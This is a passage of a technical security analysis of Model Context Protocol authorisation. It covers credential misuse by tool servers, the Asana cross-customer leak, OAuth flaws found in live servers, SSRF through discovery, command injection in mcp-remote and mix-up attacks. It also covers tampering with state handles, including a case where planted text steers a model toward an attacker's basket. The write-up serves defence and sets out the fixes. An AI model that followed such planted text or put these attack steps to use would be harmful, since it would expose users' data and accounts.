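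### One credential for every caller

Some tool servers take no credential from the user. The operator gives the server a key for an outside service at startup, and the server uses that key for every call. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call the resulting flaw caller identity confusion. The server has permission to use the outside service but doesn't check whether the current caller may use that permission. Their examples include servers for the messaging service Slack and for Amazon cloud costs. Anyone who can reach such a server can read Slack messages or billing data without a key, and the outside service receives only requests from a legitimate account.

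The researchers built a program that traces each tool's code from the incoming call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file. The program looks for an authorisation check between the two. If there was a check but its effect was unclear, they started the server and called the tool to see whether it ran. They classed 2,846 of 6,137 open-source servers (46.4%) as insecure. Some had no check, while others checked once and reused the result for later callers. The servers classed as secure in their breakdown add up to 2,554, which leaves 737 in neither group. Leaving those out raises the insecure share to 52.7%.

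Neither percentage is the share of servers an attacker could exploit. The sample includes programs built for the stdio transport, which normally have only one caller. The attack also requires the attacker to be able to send calls to a server that already holds a credential. The study is better evidence that developers tend to write tool servers for a single trusted user, which becomes dangerous when somebody later puts the same code on a network. Padilla, who tested live servers, counted 687 tools that could run shell commands and had no access controls.

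Huang and colleagues do not blame the MCP specification, which leaves the handling of stored permissions to developers. The fix is for the server to identify the caller on each request and use that caller's own credential for the outside service. If the service offers only one shared key, the server has to enforce each user's limits itself.

### When one customer sees another's data

A server that serves many companies has to keep each company's data apart, even when every user has a valid token with the right audience and scopes. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that failed to do this. According to Lyons in The Register, Asana discovered a fault on 4 June that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users at another.

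Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected and that the data at risk included task details, project information, comments and uploaded files. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) gives the same number and says more than 130,000 companies use Asana. Less than 1% of Asana's customers were therefore affected, but the server was an optional feature, so the share of its users affected was probably much higher.

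UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that no outside attacker caused the incident and that it exposed only projects, tasks and other items within the MCP user's permissions. So the fault probably exposed what a connected employee could open, not everything her company had stored.

Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. Its status notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the outage only as maintenance. Mashable reports that Asana informed customers on 16 June, twelve days after the discovery. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concludes that the server had been leaking data for a month, which fits the dates but assumes the fault was there from the launch.

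Asana's incident report did not describe the coding error, so outsiders can't tell which check was missing. According to SANS (2025), a security training organisation, Asana reset every connection to the server as part of the repair, and users had to reconnect by hand. A reset would clear any stored connection data that had mixed up customers, but Asana may have done it only as a precaution.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways the separation between customers can fail. Customers can share a cache, or a process can keep data from one customer's request when it starts on the next. For example, suppose a server caches the answer to "list open projects" using only the request text as the key. When an employee of a second company makes the same request, the server returns the first company's projects, even though the access token was correct both times.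 As with session data, the key should include an identity from the verified token, in this case the company's. Database queries should be restricted to that company too, and developers should test with at least two separate companies.

### How much does a stolen token open?

Scopes determine how much a thief can do with a token that passes every other check. If Bob steals a token that permits only reading Alice's calendar, he can see only her appointments. If the token also covers files, databases and administration, he can use those too without facing another consent page. Revoking a broad token is also more disruptive, since everything that depends on it stops working at once.

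A stolen API key often does more damage than a stolen OAuth token. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, contrasts short-lived OAuth tokens of limited scope with the long-lived keys that many MCP servers read from configuration files. It gives the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab as examples. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes organisations that give all their employees the same token. One compromised laptop then exposes everyone's access, and replacing the token means changing every user's configuration, which a large company may put off.

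MCP's guidance is that clients should start with a small set of scopes covering only low-risk actions and ask the user for more when an action needs them. But if the server's first refusal names no scopes, under the specification the client should request every scope the server lists as supported. A client that follows the rules may therefore start with the broadest token available.

The main argument for requesting few scopes is that it limits the damage from theft. It also makes the consent page easier to understand and lets anyone reading the logs see what the user was trying to do. The argument for requesting every scope is that a general-purpose client doesn't know what an unfamiliar server's scopes mean. If it requests too few, the user is interrupted repeatedly and may start approving requests without reading them. The maintainers argue that a full request leaves the decision with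 the authorisation server and the user, who can still grant no more than necessary.

That last argument is weak, because the user must decide before using any of the tools, when she knows least about what they need. An authorisation server may grant fewer scopes than the client requests, but it doesn't have to. Careful developers can still avoid the conflict by having the server name the necessary scopes in its first refusal and by keeping its public list short. The guidance counts publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. The fallback therefore does the most harm on servers whose developers gave scopes little thought, which are probably also the ones where a narrow token would be most useful.

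Starting with few scopes has limits too. When a client asks for a further scope, it should also request those it already had, so that the user doesn't lose them. By the end of a busy day, Alice's token may be nearly as broad as if the client had requested everything in the morning. The guidance lets servers ask for only the scope an action needs or add others that the client is likely to need soon. Adding them means fewer interruptions for the user, but gives a thief more access if the token is stolen.

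Even a narrow scope can't replace the server's own checks, because a scope for editing events does not establish whose events the user may edit. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives the example of a company's data store, where finance staff should see revenue forecasts and engineers should see server logs, but MCP servers typically grant access to everything or nothing. The official server for the data platform Snowflake has a tool that accepts any database query. A scope for that tool would allow all queries or none, so the limits have to come from the database account that the server uses.

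### What did tests of live sign-ins find?

Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed test of authorisation on live MCP servers. They began with the 2,428 servers in their survey that used OAuth, of which 1,118 advertised open registration. They removed duplicates, servers that turned out to need no sign-in, and 573 that they couldn't test, including 316 behind company access controls. This left 119 servers.

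The researchers signed in to each server with their own accounts, using a common coding assistant as the client, while a program recorded the traffic between client and server. The program looked for missing protections in the recorded messages, then sent altered requests to see whether the server would accept them. For example, it tried to register a client with an outside redirect URI and to use an authorisation code twice. It raised 379 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. They did not take over real users' accounts, and they tested complete attacks only in controlled environments.

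| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any redirect URI | 114 | A client that sends codes to the attacker's website |
| Sign-in works without PKCE or with its weak form | 81 | A stolen code is enough to get a token |
| Consent page does not show the redirect URI | 72 | The user cannot see where the code will go |
| Server does not strictly check the redirect URI at sign-in | 28 | Codes meant for a trusted client may go elsewhere |
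| Server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 | The attacker's client can pose as a familiar one |
| Proxy uses PKCE with clients but not with the service behind it | 12 | Weaker protection for codes in the second sign-in |
| Proxy accepts an altered address in the state value | 7 | The proxy forwards the code to the attacker |
| Authorisation code works more than once | 6 | Further tokens from a used code |
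| State value is missing or predictable | 3 | Forged sign-in requests |

Every server had at least one flaw, though the counts in the table add up to 335, not the 325 the paper reports. Some flaws are much more serious in combination. On one server for managing documents, an attacker could replace the redirect URI and leave out PKCE. A victim who approved the sign-in would send her code to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token without knowing any secret. Zhou and colleagues received nine CVE numbers for their findings, seven of them for registration that accepted any redirect URI.

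The finding that every server was flawed calls for some caution because the study included only servers with open registration. It is therefore unsurprising that registration flaws were the most common. The selection also excluded servers behind company access controls, which are probably better protected. Accepting an unknown redirect URI is close to the purpose of open registration, since a server can't know every legitimate client's address in advance. Doing so allows a takeover only if the victim then approves the attacker's client or the server fails to ask for her approval.

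Ordinary OAuth services don't do well either. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, an earlier study that found at least one unaddressed threat at 97 of 100 OAuth providers. Among the providers that supported PKCE, OAuch could weaken or remove it at 43%. The corresponding share of the 119 MCP servers was 68%, though the two samples differ too much for an exact comparison. PKCE matters more for MCP because desktop clients can't keep a permanent secret and have little else to tie a code to the program that requested it. An authorisation server can close this gap by refusing every sign-in request that lacks PKCE's hashed secret, which requires no change to its clients' registrations.

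## What can go wrong while a client finds the login service and signs in?

In most uses of OAuth, a developer chooses the authorisation server in advance and writes its address into the application. An MCP client often can't work this way, because it may connect to a tool server its developer has never heard of. Instead, the tool server supplies the address where the user should sign in. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client with no prior information can find the right authorisation server in two fetches, without a configuration file or a manually pasted secret. But the client follows these addresses before there is any reason to trust their source, so a malicious tool server can control where the client goes next.

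### Who controls each address?

The chain starts when the tool server refuses the client's first request with HTTP status 401.

| What the client uses | Where it gets the address | Who controls the address |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Configuration or a registry | Alice, or whoever wrote the entry she used |
| Resource metadata document | Header of the 401 response | The tool server |
| Authorisation server | Resource metadata document | The tool server |
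| Authorisation server's metadata document | The client adds a standard path to the authorisation server's address | The tool server, through its choice of authorisation server |
| Sign-in page, registration address and token endpoint | Authorisation server's metadata document | The authorisation server, which may also be Bob's |
| Redirect URI | The client's own settings | The client |

If the 401 response contains no address, the client looks for the resource metadata at standard locations on the tool server's own host.

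An authorisation server's metadata contains its issuer, the web address that identifies the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to reject the metadata if the issuer differs from the address the client used to find it. Bob therefore can't pass off metadata on his own host as that of `login.example.com`.

The check does not prove that an authorisation server is honest, or require the sign-in page and token endpoint to be on the same host. A client also can't require everything to be on the tool server's host, because many companies use an outside identity provider for sign-in.

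### Addresses inside the network

Discovery can make the client fetch an internal address, just as a tool argument can make a tool server fetch one. Bob's server answers the first request with a 401 response that points to an address inside Alice's network, and the client requests it. Alice does not have to sign in or call a tool for this to happen.

The damage depends on where the client runs. On Alice's laptop, it can reach other local programs and the office network. A hosted assistant may run its client on a cloud machine, where the metadata service can provide credentials. Bob does not normally see the reply, but according to Model Context Protocol's security guidance, error messages can reveal parts of it to him. The client also sends POST requests to the registration and token endpoints, and these requests could change something on an internal service.

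Belt, in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, tested this on the official Python SDK. He ran a malicious server on one port and a listener on another, and gave his test client only the server's address. After the server refused it once, the client sent a request to the listener. The SDK did check that the metadata belonged to the tool server, but it checked the document's contents, after the request had gone out. Belt found the same order of steps in the TypeScript SDK's code.

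Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking, and he published before a patch was public. He also lists Claude Desktop and Claude Code as vulnerable, but he tested a small client of his own, so he seems to have inferred this from the SDKs.

Belt proposes that clients fetch the resource metadata only if its address has the same scheme, host and port as the tool server. This rule leaves at least one variant of the attack open, although Belt expects it to block them all. Bob can publish a valid document on his own host that lists an internal address as the authorisation server. The client then requests metadata from that address, as it did in another of Belt's tests. A same-host rule can't cover this request, because legitimate authorisation servers are often on a different host from the tool server. The client therefore also has to block internal addresses, which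 Belt suggests only as an extra layer.

A client has to apply that block at every step. ToolHive, a program that runs tool servers in isolated containers, had functions for rejecting private addresses. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026), ToolHive's discovery code never called them, and this code ran outside the containers. Miggo's *Security Advisory* adds that ToolHive required HTTPS for the first metadata address but then followed redirects to any address. Bob could supply an HTTPS address on his own website, which would pass the check, and then redirect ToolHive to an internal system. Version 0.31.0 fixes the flaw.

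As with tool arguments, the client must connect to the exact IP address it checked, because Bob's DNS server could answer a second lookup with an internal address. Hand-written filters also miss unusual ways of writing an address. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857* describes a filter that blocked localhost in its usual forms but let it through as an IPv4 address embedded in an IPv6 address.

MCP's guidance therefore advises developers not to write their own filters. For hosted clients it recommends an egress proxy, a separate program that handles all outgoing requests and blocks those to internal addresses. A company that runs its own authorisation server on an internal network will need to allow that one address, but it can keep blocking all other internal addresses.

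Spring AI's MCP security library had a similar flaw, but only when dynamic client registration was switched on, as GCVE's *GHSA-QJP4-4JVR-XQG3* (2026) explains. OSV's *CVE-2026-45609* (2026) rates the flaw 7.2 for severity and lists version 0.1.9 as the fix. ToolHive's flaw scores only 4.7, partly because the score is based on the assumption that a user has to add the malicious server first.

### When opening the login page runs a command

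Once the client has the authorisation server's metadata, it opens the sign-in address listed there. If Bob wrote the metadata, he chose the text the client passes to the browser or the operating system.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw that can let an untrusted server run operating system commands on the client's machine. The program mcp-remote lets a host that supports only local tool servers reach remote ones. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and is fixed in version 0.1.16. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), rates it critical, with a score of 9.6, and lists no known exploitation as of its publication on 9 July 2025.

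To open the browser on Windows, mcp-remote used a library that put the address into a command for PowerShell, a command-line program. PowerShell can execute part of a text as an instruction, so a command hidden in the address would run on Alice's machine. At first JFrog could start programs but not give them arguments, because the code that parsed the address encoded any spaces. JFrog then found a form of address that the parser left unchanged, which gave it full control. On macOS and Linux the library did not use a shell, and JFrog could only start programs with limited control over their arguments.

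Alice had little chance to notice the attack, because mcp-remote opened the address automatically when her host connected. The attack could work even with an honest tool server if she used plain HTTP, because someone on her local network could replace the server's reply with their own.

Other clients had similar flaws. mcp-remote used the official TypeScript SDK to sign in, and the SDK code that JFrog reproduces accepted addresses that were not web addresses. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* demonstrates code execution through Claude Code. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* reports flaws in how Gemini CLI, VS Code, Windsurf, MCP Inspector and other clients handle authorisation, with consequences including code execution and account takeover.

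Some addresses contain code instead of a location. If a web-based client passes one to the browser's function for opening a window, the browser may run that code as part of the client's own page. This is especially serious for clients that, like MCP Inspector, have a local proxy that can start programs. Inspector's secret token stops other websites from using its proxy, but a script inside Inspector's own page could read the token and use it to run commands.

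The Model Context Protocol's guidance requires clients to accept only HTTP and HTTPS sign-in addresses, with plain HTTP reserved for local development, and never to open them through a shell. Clients need both rules because JFrog also got a command to run from an address that began with `http`. Checking the scheme alone would therefore not have protected mcp-remote on Windows.

Neither rule stops phishing. Bob can supply an ordinary HTTPS address for a page that imitates a login page Alice knows, and the client cannot recognise the imitation. Alice would have to notice the wrong domain in her browser.

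### How an honest server's code reaches a dishonest one

Bob can also steal access when Alice signs in on a genuine page. In a mix-up attack, the client receives an authorisation code from an honest authorisation server and sends it to a dishonest one. Suppose the calendar company's authorisation server is `login.example.com` and Bob runs his own at `login.bob.example`:

1. Alice connects her assistant to Bob's tool server, which names `login.bob.example` as its authorisation server. Bob's metadata gives its true issuer, so it passes the check.
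2. The client generates a PKCE secret, records that it is signing in with Bob's server, and opens Bob's sign-in address with the hash of the secret attached.
3. Bob's server redirects Alice's browser to `login.example.com`. It keeps the hash but changes the `resource` parameter to the calendar server's address.
4. Alice sees the calendar company's real sign-in page, with the name of her own assistant on it. She approves, and the company's server sends an authorisation code to the assistant.
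5. The client still has Bob's server on record for this sign-in, so it sends the code and the PKCE secret to Bob's token endpoint.
6. Bob presents both to `login.example.com` and receives an access token for Alice's calendar.

PKCE does not prevent this because it only checks that whoever redeems the code has the secret, and the client has just given the secret to Bob. The `resource` parameter doesn't help either, since Bob changes it on the way. The attack also requires the honest server to recognise the client's ID. If the client uses a client ID metadata document, any authorisation server that supports the method will accept it. With dynamic registration, Bob could register the client at the honest server himself and pass on the ID. The attack is easiest against desktop clients, which have no permanent secret to present when they redeem a code.

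To stop the attack, the client must learn who issued the code before sending it anywhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that authorisation servers add their issuer to the sign-in response in a field named `iss`. In step 5, the client would compare `https://login.example.com` from the response with `https://login.bob.example` from its record, find that they differ, and stop. Bob can't change the field because the response travels from the honest server through Alice's browser to her client, without passing through his server.

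An authorisation server can declare in its metadata that it sends this field. The client's action depends on that declaration and on the response:

| Metadata declares the issuer field | Field is in the response | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continue |

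In a mix-up attack the client reads Bob's metadata, so Bob can leave out the declaration. If the honest server sends the field, the client still compares it and stops; otherwise, the client continues and sends Bob the code. Alice's protection therefore depends on the calendar company, whose server may have no connection with Bob's tool server. The maintainers expect a future revision to make the field compulsory. Until then, a client that rejected every response without it would also lock users out of honest servers that have not added it.

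The comparison must be exact, including trailing slashes and capital letters, so an operator who writes the issuer in two slightly different ways will break sign-in for their own users. The comparison also depends on the earlier metadata check. If the client had accepted a document from Bob's host that gave `https://login.example.com` as its issuer, it would have recorded that value, and the honest server's response would have matched it.

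If Bob takes over a tool server, he can change its metadata to name his own authorisation server. A client that reuses its stored credentials there gives Bob its secret. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) therefore requires clients that registered dynamically to register again when the authorisation server changes. If somebody set up the credentials by hand, the client should show an error instead.

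### What does a client's ID prove?

Authorisation servers also receive sign-in requests from applications they don't know. With dynamic registration, the server has no evidence that the name an application gives is true.

A client ID metadata document provides some evidence. The client's ID is the address of a file like this one, shortened from the specification's example:

```
{"client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json",
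 "client_name": "Example MCP Client",
 "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"]}
```

The authorisation server fetches the file, checks that the `client_id` inside matches the file's address exactly, and accepts only the redirect URIs it lists. This proves that whoever controls `app.example.com` published this name and these redirect URIs. Bob can't use the ID to have the code sent to his own website. He can still publish a file on his own domain that gives the client the same name, so the consent page has to show the domain as well.

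The Model Context Protocol proposal for this method bases trust on the client's domain instead of prior registration. A company can therefore accept only assistants from domains it trusts, without registering each one by hand. A public server can accept any domain, or check the reputation and age of unfamiliar ones.

The evidence is much weaker for desktop applications. The file above lists localhost as the address for the code, and control of a domain doesn't show which program on Alice's machine is listening there. If Bob gets a program onto her machine, it can start a sign-in with the assistant's ID, listen on localhost and receive the code. Alice sees the assistant's real name and domain on the consent page. PKCE does not help, because Bob's program generated the secret.

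The Model Context Protocol's guidance assumes that Bob's program can use any port. A server that accepts only the listed port makes the attack harder, but the program could take that port while the assistant is closed. Dynamic registration has the same weakness. But a metadata document may make the false request more convincing, because the consent page shows a genuine domain.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to show the host name of the redirect URI, and recommends an extra warning for clients that use only localhost redirect URIs. Legitimate desktop assistants will trigger that warning too, so users will probably learn to ignore it. A metadata document can also support a stronger check, in which the client proves it holds a private key. This check works for a hosted assistant, but a desktop application that ships the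 same key to every user can't keep it secret.

Fetching the file puts the authorisation server at risk. Bob can submit an internal address as his client ID, and the server may then request a private administration page that he could not reach himself. The defences are the same as for clients, including blocking private addresses and using an egress proxy. One of the specification's diagrams shows the server fetching the file only after the user has signed in. Following that order limits the attack to people with an account.

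Clients will need to support both metadata documents and dynamic registration for some time, because dynamic registration remains in the protocol for authorisation servers that do not support metadata documents. The earliest revision that can remove it is the first one released on or after 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's list of deprecated features. Until then, clients should first try an ID arranged in advance, if they have one, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and ask the user only if none of these works.

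## Does removing sessions from the protocol close these holes?

A server that supports only the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol has no session IDs for an attacker to steal. According to the protocol's transport text, it should ignore any session ID an older client sends, refuse requests to open a GET stream, and ignore requests to resume a broken one. But many servers still need to store information between calls, and their developers can repeat the old ownership mistakes wherever they now store it.

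### What each removal ends

| What the revision removed | Attack that this ends | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Session ID | Using a leaked or predicted ID to act in another user's session | An attacker may be able to use a leaked state handle in the same way |
| Handshake | Filling a server's memory by starting sessions and abandoning them | Tools that create stored data can still fill the memory |
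| GET stream | Taking over another client's stream, or planting an event on it through a shared queue | Servers still send change notices on one kind of long-lived stream |
| Resumption | Collecting messages that another user missed, or having a planted answer redelivered | A client may repeat an action when it resends a lost call |
| Free-standing server requests | Showing a question to a user who did not start the call | A malicious server can still ask questions during a call |

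The tool catalogue no longer varies between connections, according to the Model Context Protocol's changelog. Bob therefore can't add administrative tools to Alice's catalogue by making a call in her session.

Without resumption, a client that loses its connection before receiving the answer to a call has to send the call again. If the calendar server has already created an event, Alice may end up with two.

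The revision alone does not prevent the TypeScript SDK's mix-up of answers, because that also occurred on servers without sessions. The SDK's new design does prevent it. In the Agentic AI Foundation's migration example, the server creates a new server object for every request, so clients never share one.

The remaining long-lived stream is the response to a `subscriptions/listen` request. It carries only the kinds of change notice that the client asked for, never tool results or questions. The client opens it with an ordinary POST, so the server can check the access token first. The server should also check that the user may read each resource she wants to follow. Operators who run several copies of a server still need a shared channel to pass notices between the copies. If that channel sends every notice to every listener, Bob could learn when one of Alice's files changes.

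### One basket, two callers

A server that needs continuity now issues a state handle, which the model returns as a tool argument. Suppose a shop's server gives Alice the handle `basket-52c9` when her assistant starts an order. Bob also has an account at the shop, and he finds her handle in a support ticket. He sends this call with his own access token:

```
{"name": "view_basket",
 "arguments": {"basket_id": "basket-52c9"}}
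```

The token is valid, so the server accepts the call. What Bob receives depends on how the server looks up the basket:

```
Without an ownership check:  look up "basket-52c9"      → Alice's basket
With an ownership check:     look up "bob:basket-52c9"  → nothing found
```

The second version uses the same kind of key that is recommended for session data. Without the check, he could see her order and any delivery address stored with it. He could also change the order if the other tools have the same flaw.

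The Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. Tying the handle to the user is what stops Bob, but the guidance only recommends this, as it does for session IDs.

An SDK can check session ownership in one place, because every session ID arrives in the same header. It can't do this for handles, because it can't distinguish them from other arguments. The shop's developer therefore has to add the check to the tools for viewing, changing and paying for a basket. The safest way is to write one lookup function that includes the check and use it in every tool.

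The guidance also recommends random handles that expire. On a server without sign-in, randomness and expiry are the only protection, because the server can't check whether a handle belongs to the user presenting it.

### When the model can see the handle

A state handle arrives in a tool result and becomes part of the conversation. Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, points out that people copy conversations into tickets, chat messages and shared transcripts, and the handle is copied with them. More people will probably see handles this way than could read the server logs where session IDs leaked. A host can't easily remove handles from a transcript because nothing marks them as sensitive.

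The model also chooses which handle to send, so Bob could create a basket and put its handle in text that Alice's model reads. If the model uses that handle, Alice's items and perhaps her address go into a basket that Bob can open. The ownership check prevents this too, because the server looks for Bob's basket under Alice's name and finds nothing. But if Alice has two baskets and the text causes the model to use the wrong one, the check passes because she owns both.

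A leaked handle is less dangerous than a leaked session ID in one respect. The handle gives access to one basket, whereas a session ID could give access to everything the server had stored in the session.

### The state that a client hands back

When a server ends a call to ask the user a question, it can give the client a block of state, called `requestState`, to return unchanged with the repeated call. A dishonest client can edit the block before returning it.

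Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes a server that is about to delete three files. Its state lists the files and shows that the user has not yet confirmed the deletion. A client could mark the deletion as confirmed and replace the three files with one it chose. If the server trusts the state, it deletes that file without asking anyone. Encoding the state in Base64 makes it look unreadable but doesn't protect it, because anyone can decode, edit and re-encode it.

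A keyed hash reveals such changes. The server uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the state, and nobody without the key can compute the right tag for an altered version. An ordinary hash would not work, because the client could simply compute a new one. Suppose Alice asks at 12:00 to delete calendar events 12 and 15:

```
payload = {"user":    "alice",
           "request": SHA-256(tools/call, delete_events, [12, 15]),
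           "expires": 12:10,
           "state":   "waiting for confirmation"}

tag          = HMAC-SHA256(server's secret key, payload)
requestState = payload + tag
```

When the client repeats the call, the server recomputes the tag. It then compares the user with the one in the access token, compares the request with the hash, and checks the time.

| What comes back | What the server does |
|---|---|
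| Bob changes his own state to "confirmed" | Rejects it, because the tag does not match |
| Bob sends Alice's state with his own access token | Rejects it, because the user does not match |
| A client returns the state with a request to delete event 90 | Rejects it, because the request does not match |
| Alice's client returns the state at 12:15 | Rejects it, because it has expired |
| Alice's client returns the same state twice before 12:10 | Accepts it both times |

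Accepting the state twice does little harm when the action is deleting an event, because the event is already gone the second time. For an action such as redeeming a voucher, the server has to record which states it has accepted, so it still needs some storage.

The tag also can't show that a person answered the question. The client sends the answer alongside the state, so a dishonest client can fill in "yes" itself. A confirmation can protect Alice from her model's mistakes, but the server must not treat it as permission for anything her token doesn't allow.

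Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat state returned by clients as if an attacker controlled it. If the state affects authorisation, access to data or business logic, the server must protect it against tampering and reject any state that fails the integrity check. The specification recommends, but does not require, including the user, a short expiry time and the original request in the state. A server that needs a state to work only once must enforce that itself. The specification leaves the format, algorithm and key management to developers, and the official SDKs have made different choices.

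| | Python SDK, standard server | Python SDK, low-level server | TypeScript SDK's optional helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects state by default | Yes | No | No |
| Client can read the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ties state to the user | Yes, if the SDK can identify the user | No | Only if the developer adds this |
| Ties state to the request | Yes | No | Only if the developer adds this |
| Default lifetime | Ten minutes for each round | None | Ten minutes |

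The Python SDK's default is much safer. Model Context Protocol's *request_state* shows that the standard server encrypts the state and rejects it if any check fails, even if the failure comes from a bug in the developer's own encryption code. But each process generates its own key by default, so an operator running several copies of a server has to give them a shared key. Otherwise, a repeated call that reaches a different copy fails and the user has to start again.

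The user checks in both SDKs have gaps. The Python SDK's user check, like its session check, has a gap when the token-checking code supplies no user ID. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* warns that Bob could then present Alice's state if they use the same assistant. If a proxy in front of the server handles sign-in, the SDK can't check the user unless the developer supplies an identity.

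The TypeScript SDK's weakness is in an example that developers are likely to copy. Model Context Protocol's *server/requestStateCodec*, the beta documentation for the helper, suggests tying the state to the method and the client ID. The method is `tools/call` for every tool, so this does not prevent a client from using the state with a different tool. It also does not distinguish between two users of the same assistant. The same page describes user binding as a requirement of the specification, but it is only a recommendation.

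### Metadata and headers

The client fills in the metadata field in each request, and nobody signs it. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the security company Akamai, warns that an attacker could add values that identify them as an administrator or as already logged in. It also says that the new revision introduced this field, but the November 2025 revision already had it. The new revision makes every request depend on the field, so more servers will read it.

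A server should take the user's identity only from the access token. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* tells developers not to base security decisions on the client's name, which the client supplies itself. Servers should be similarly cautious about the client's list of supported features. Bob's client could falsely report that it can't show questions to a user, to try to get the server to delete files without confirmation. The server should refuse the action in that case, as Körbächer advises.

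Gateways can also authorise requests directly from the headers that repeat the method and tool name, according to the Model Context Protocol's release post. Suppose a company's gateway lets Bob list events but not delete them. He sends a request with `list_events` in the header and `delete_events` in the body. The gateway reads the header and admits the request, and a server that reads only the body deletes the events.

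Servers must reject such a mismatch, so the gateway's rule is reliable only if the server behind it performs this check. Older revisions have no such check, so the transport text recommends that gateways which enforce rules based on these headers reject requests from those revisions. Many companies will be reluctant to lock out their older clients, but a gateway can serve them safely if it reads the tool name from the body of their requests.

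A server can also mark arguments in a tool's description, and clients must copy every marked argument into a header. In the specification's example, a database tool marks its `region` argument so that the network can send the query to the right place. If a developer marks a password or an API key, every proxy that handles the request can read it and may log it. Base64 encoding, which the specification uses for unusual characters, does not hide it. Developers should be just as careful with state handles, because marking `basket_id` would put it in the same logs that used to leak session IDs.

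### Shared caches and background tasks

Servers must now state how long a client may keep certain results and whether shared caches may store them. If the calendar server wrongly marks Alice's calendar file as public, a cache between the clients and the server may store her copy and give it to Bob when he requests the same file. The server never receives Bob's request, so it can't check his token or log the leak. The TypeScript SDK marks results as private by default and sets their storage time to zero. Developers should change this only for content that is the same for everyone.

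Background tasks create a different imbalance, because a single cheap request can start a long and expensive job. Disconnecting does not stop the job, since the server has already answered the request with a task handle. Zavodchik and colleagues call this a massive denial-of-service risk. If each job runs for ten minutes and an attacker starts one every second, the number running at once is:

```
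1 job per second × 600 seconds = 600 jobs
```

A limit of three unfinished jobs per user would hold an attacker to three for each account they control. The risk is older than the new revision, because the November 2025 revision already had tasks as an experimental feature. The redesign removes the request for listing tasks, so an attacker can't use it to discover other people's task handles. But a task handle still needs the same ownership check as a basket, or anyone who obtains the handle could collect the result.

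Pik and the Akamai researchers also warn about MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server show interactive panels inside the host. A malicious panel could imitate a login form, or one user could store a script that runs when another user opens the panel. The host must run panels in a sandbox, which limits what a script can reach but does not stop a panel from showing a convincing fake form. These risks come from the extension and are unrelated to the removal of sessions.

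### Eliminated or replaced?

The Akamai researchers write that the revision eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, but they also warn that attackers could guess identifiers or alter returned state to take over another user's work. That warning is close to the view of Pik, a product manager at Backslash Security, who argues that handle hijacking replaces session hijacking.

Akamai's description is right for a weather service that stores nothing between calls, because there is nothing left to hijack. Pik's is closer for the shop, since a missing ownership check has the same result whether Bob presents a session ID or a basket handle. The revision is still an improvement overall, because fewer servers will hold state they don't need and each handle gives access to less. The improvement is smallest for servers with many tools that share stored data, because developers have more places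 to forget the check.

Pik makes the old design look safer than it was. Her comparison describes session IDs as tied to the user or the connection, but most official SDKs did not tie them to either. She also says that the revision removes roots, the mechanism that kept agents within chosen folders. Roots still works during the deprecation period, and it was only a list of folders sent at the server's request, which a malicious server could ignore. Her example of an agent that read 340 unrelated files predates the revision.

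Akamai and Backslash both sell security products, and each company's article ends by recommending the kind of protection it sells. Akamai recommends blocking attacks before they reach the server. Backslash, which sells software for employees' computers, argues that network tools can't see handles. That is true when the tool server runs on the user's own machine, but a handle for a remote server travels in the body of the request, where a gateway can read it. Neither product removes the need for an ownership check in the server, which has the record of who owns each handle. Both articles appeared before the final specification, and neither reports testing a server that uses it.

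### How long will old and new versions run side by side?

The maintainers have published no figure for the share of clients or servers that use the new revision. They report in their release post that the TypeScript and Python SDKs have each passed a billion total downloads, but download counts do not show which revision a program uses. Several companies, including Cloudflare and Amazon, announced support on release day. Supabase, a database company, said its server already ran without sessions, so its main gain was the ability to ask users for confirmation.

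Updating the SDK does not switch a program to the new revision. In version 2 of the TypeScript SDK, clients still perform the old handshake unless the developer chooses otherwise. A client in automatic mode first sends a request in the new format and falls back to the old handshake if the server does not recognise it. Measuring adoption by counting requests in the new format will therefore include some clients that go on to use the old handshake.

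The fallback also lets a malicious server get a client in automatic mode to use the old rules by behaving like an older server. Those rules allow the server to send questions and prompts on an open stream. A developer can prevent this only by restricting the client to the new revision, but then the client can't connect to any server that hasn't been updated.

The TypeScript SDK's new server entry point accepts both protocol revisions at one address and by default serves older clients without sessions. This removes the session attacks for those clients too, but the server can't ask their users questions during a call. A developer whose tools depend on sessions can send the older traffic to the existing code instead. An attacker with a leaked session ID then only has to use the old format, so the server still needs every earlier session fix.

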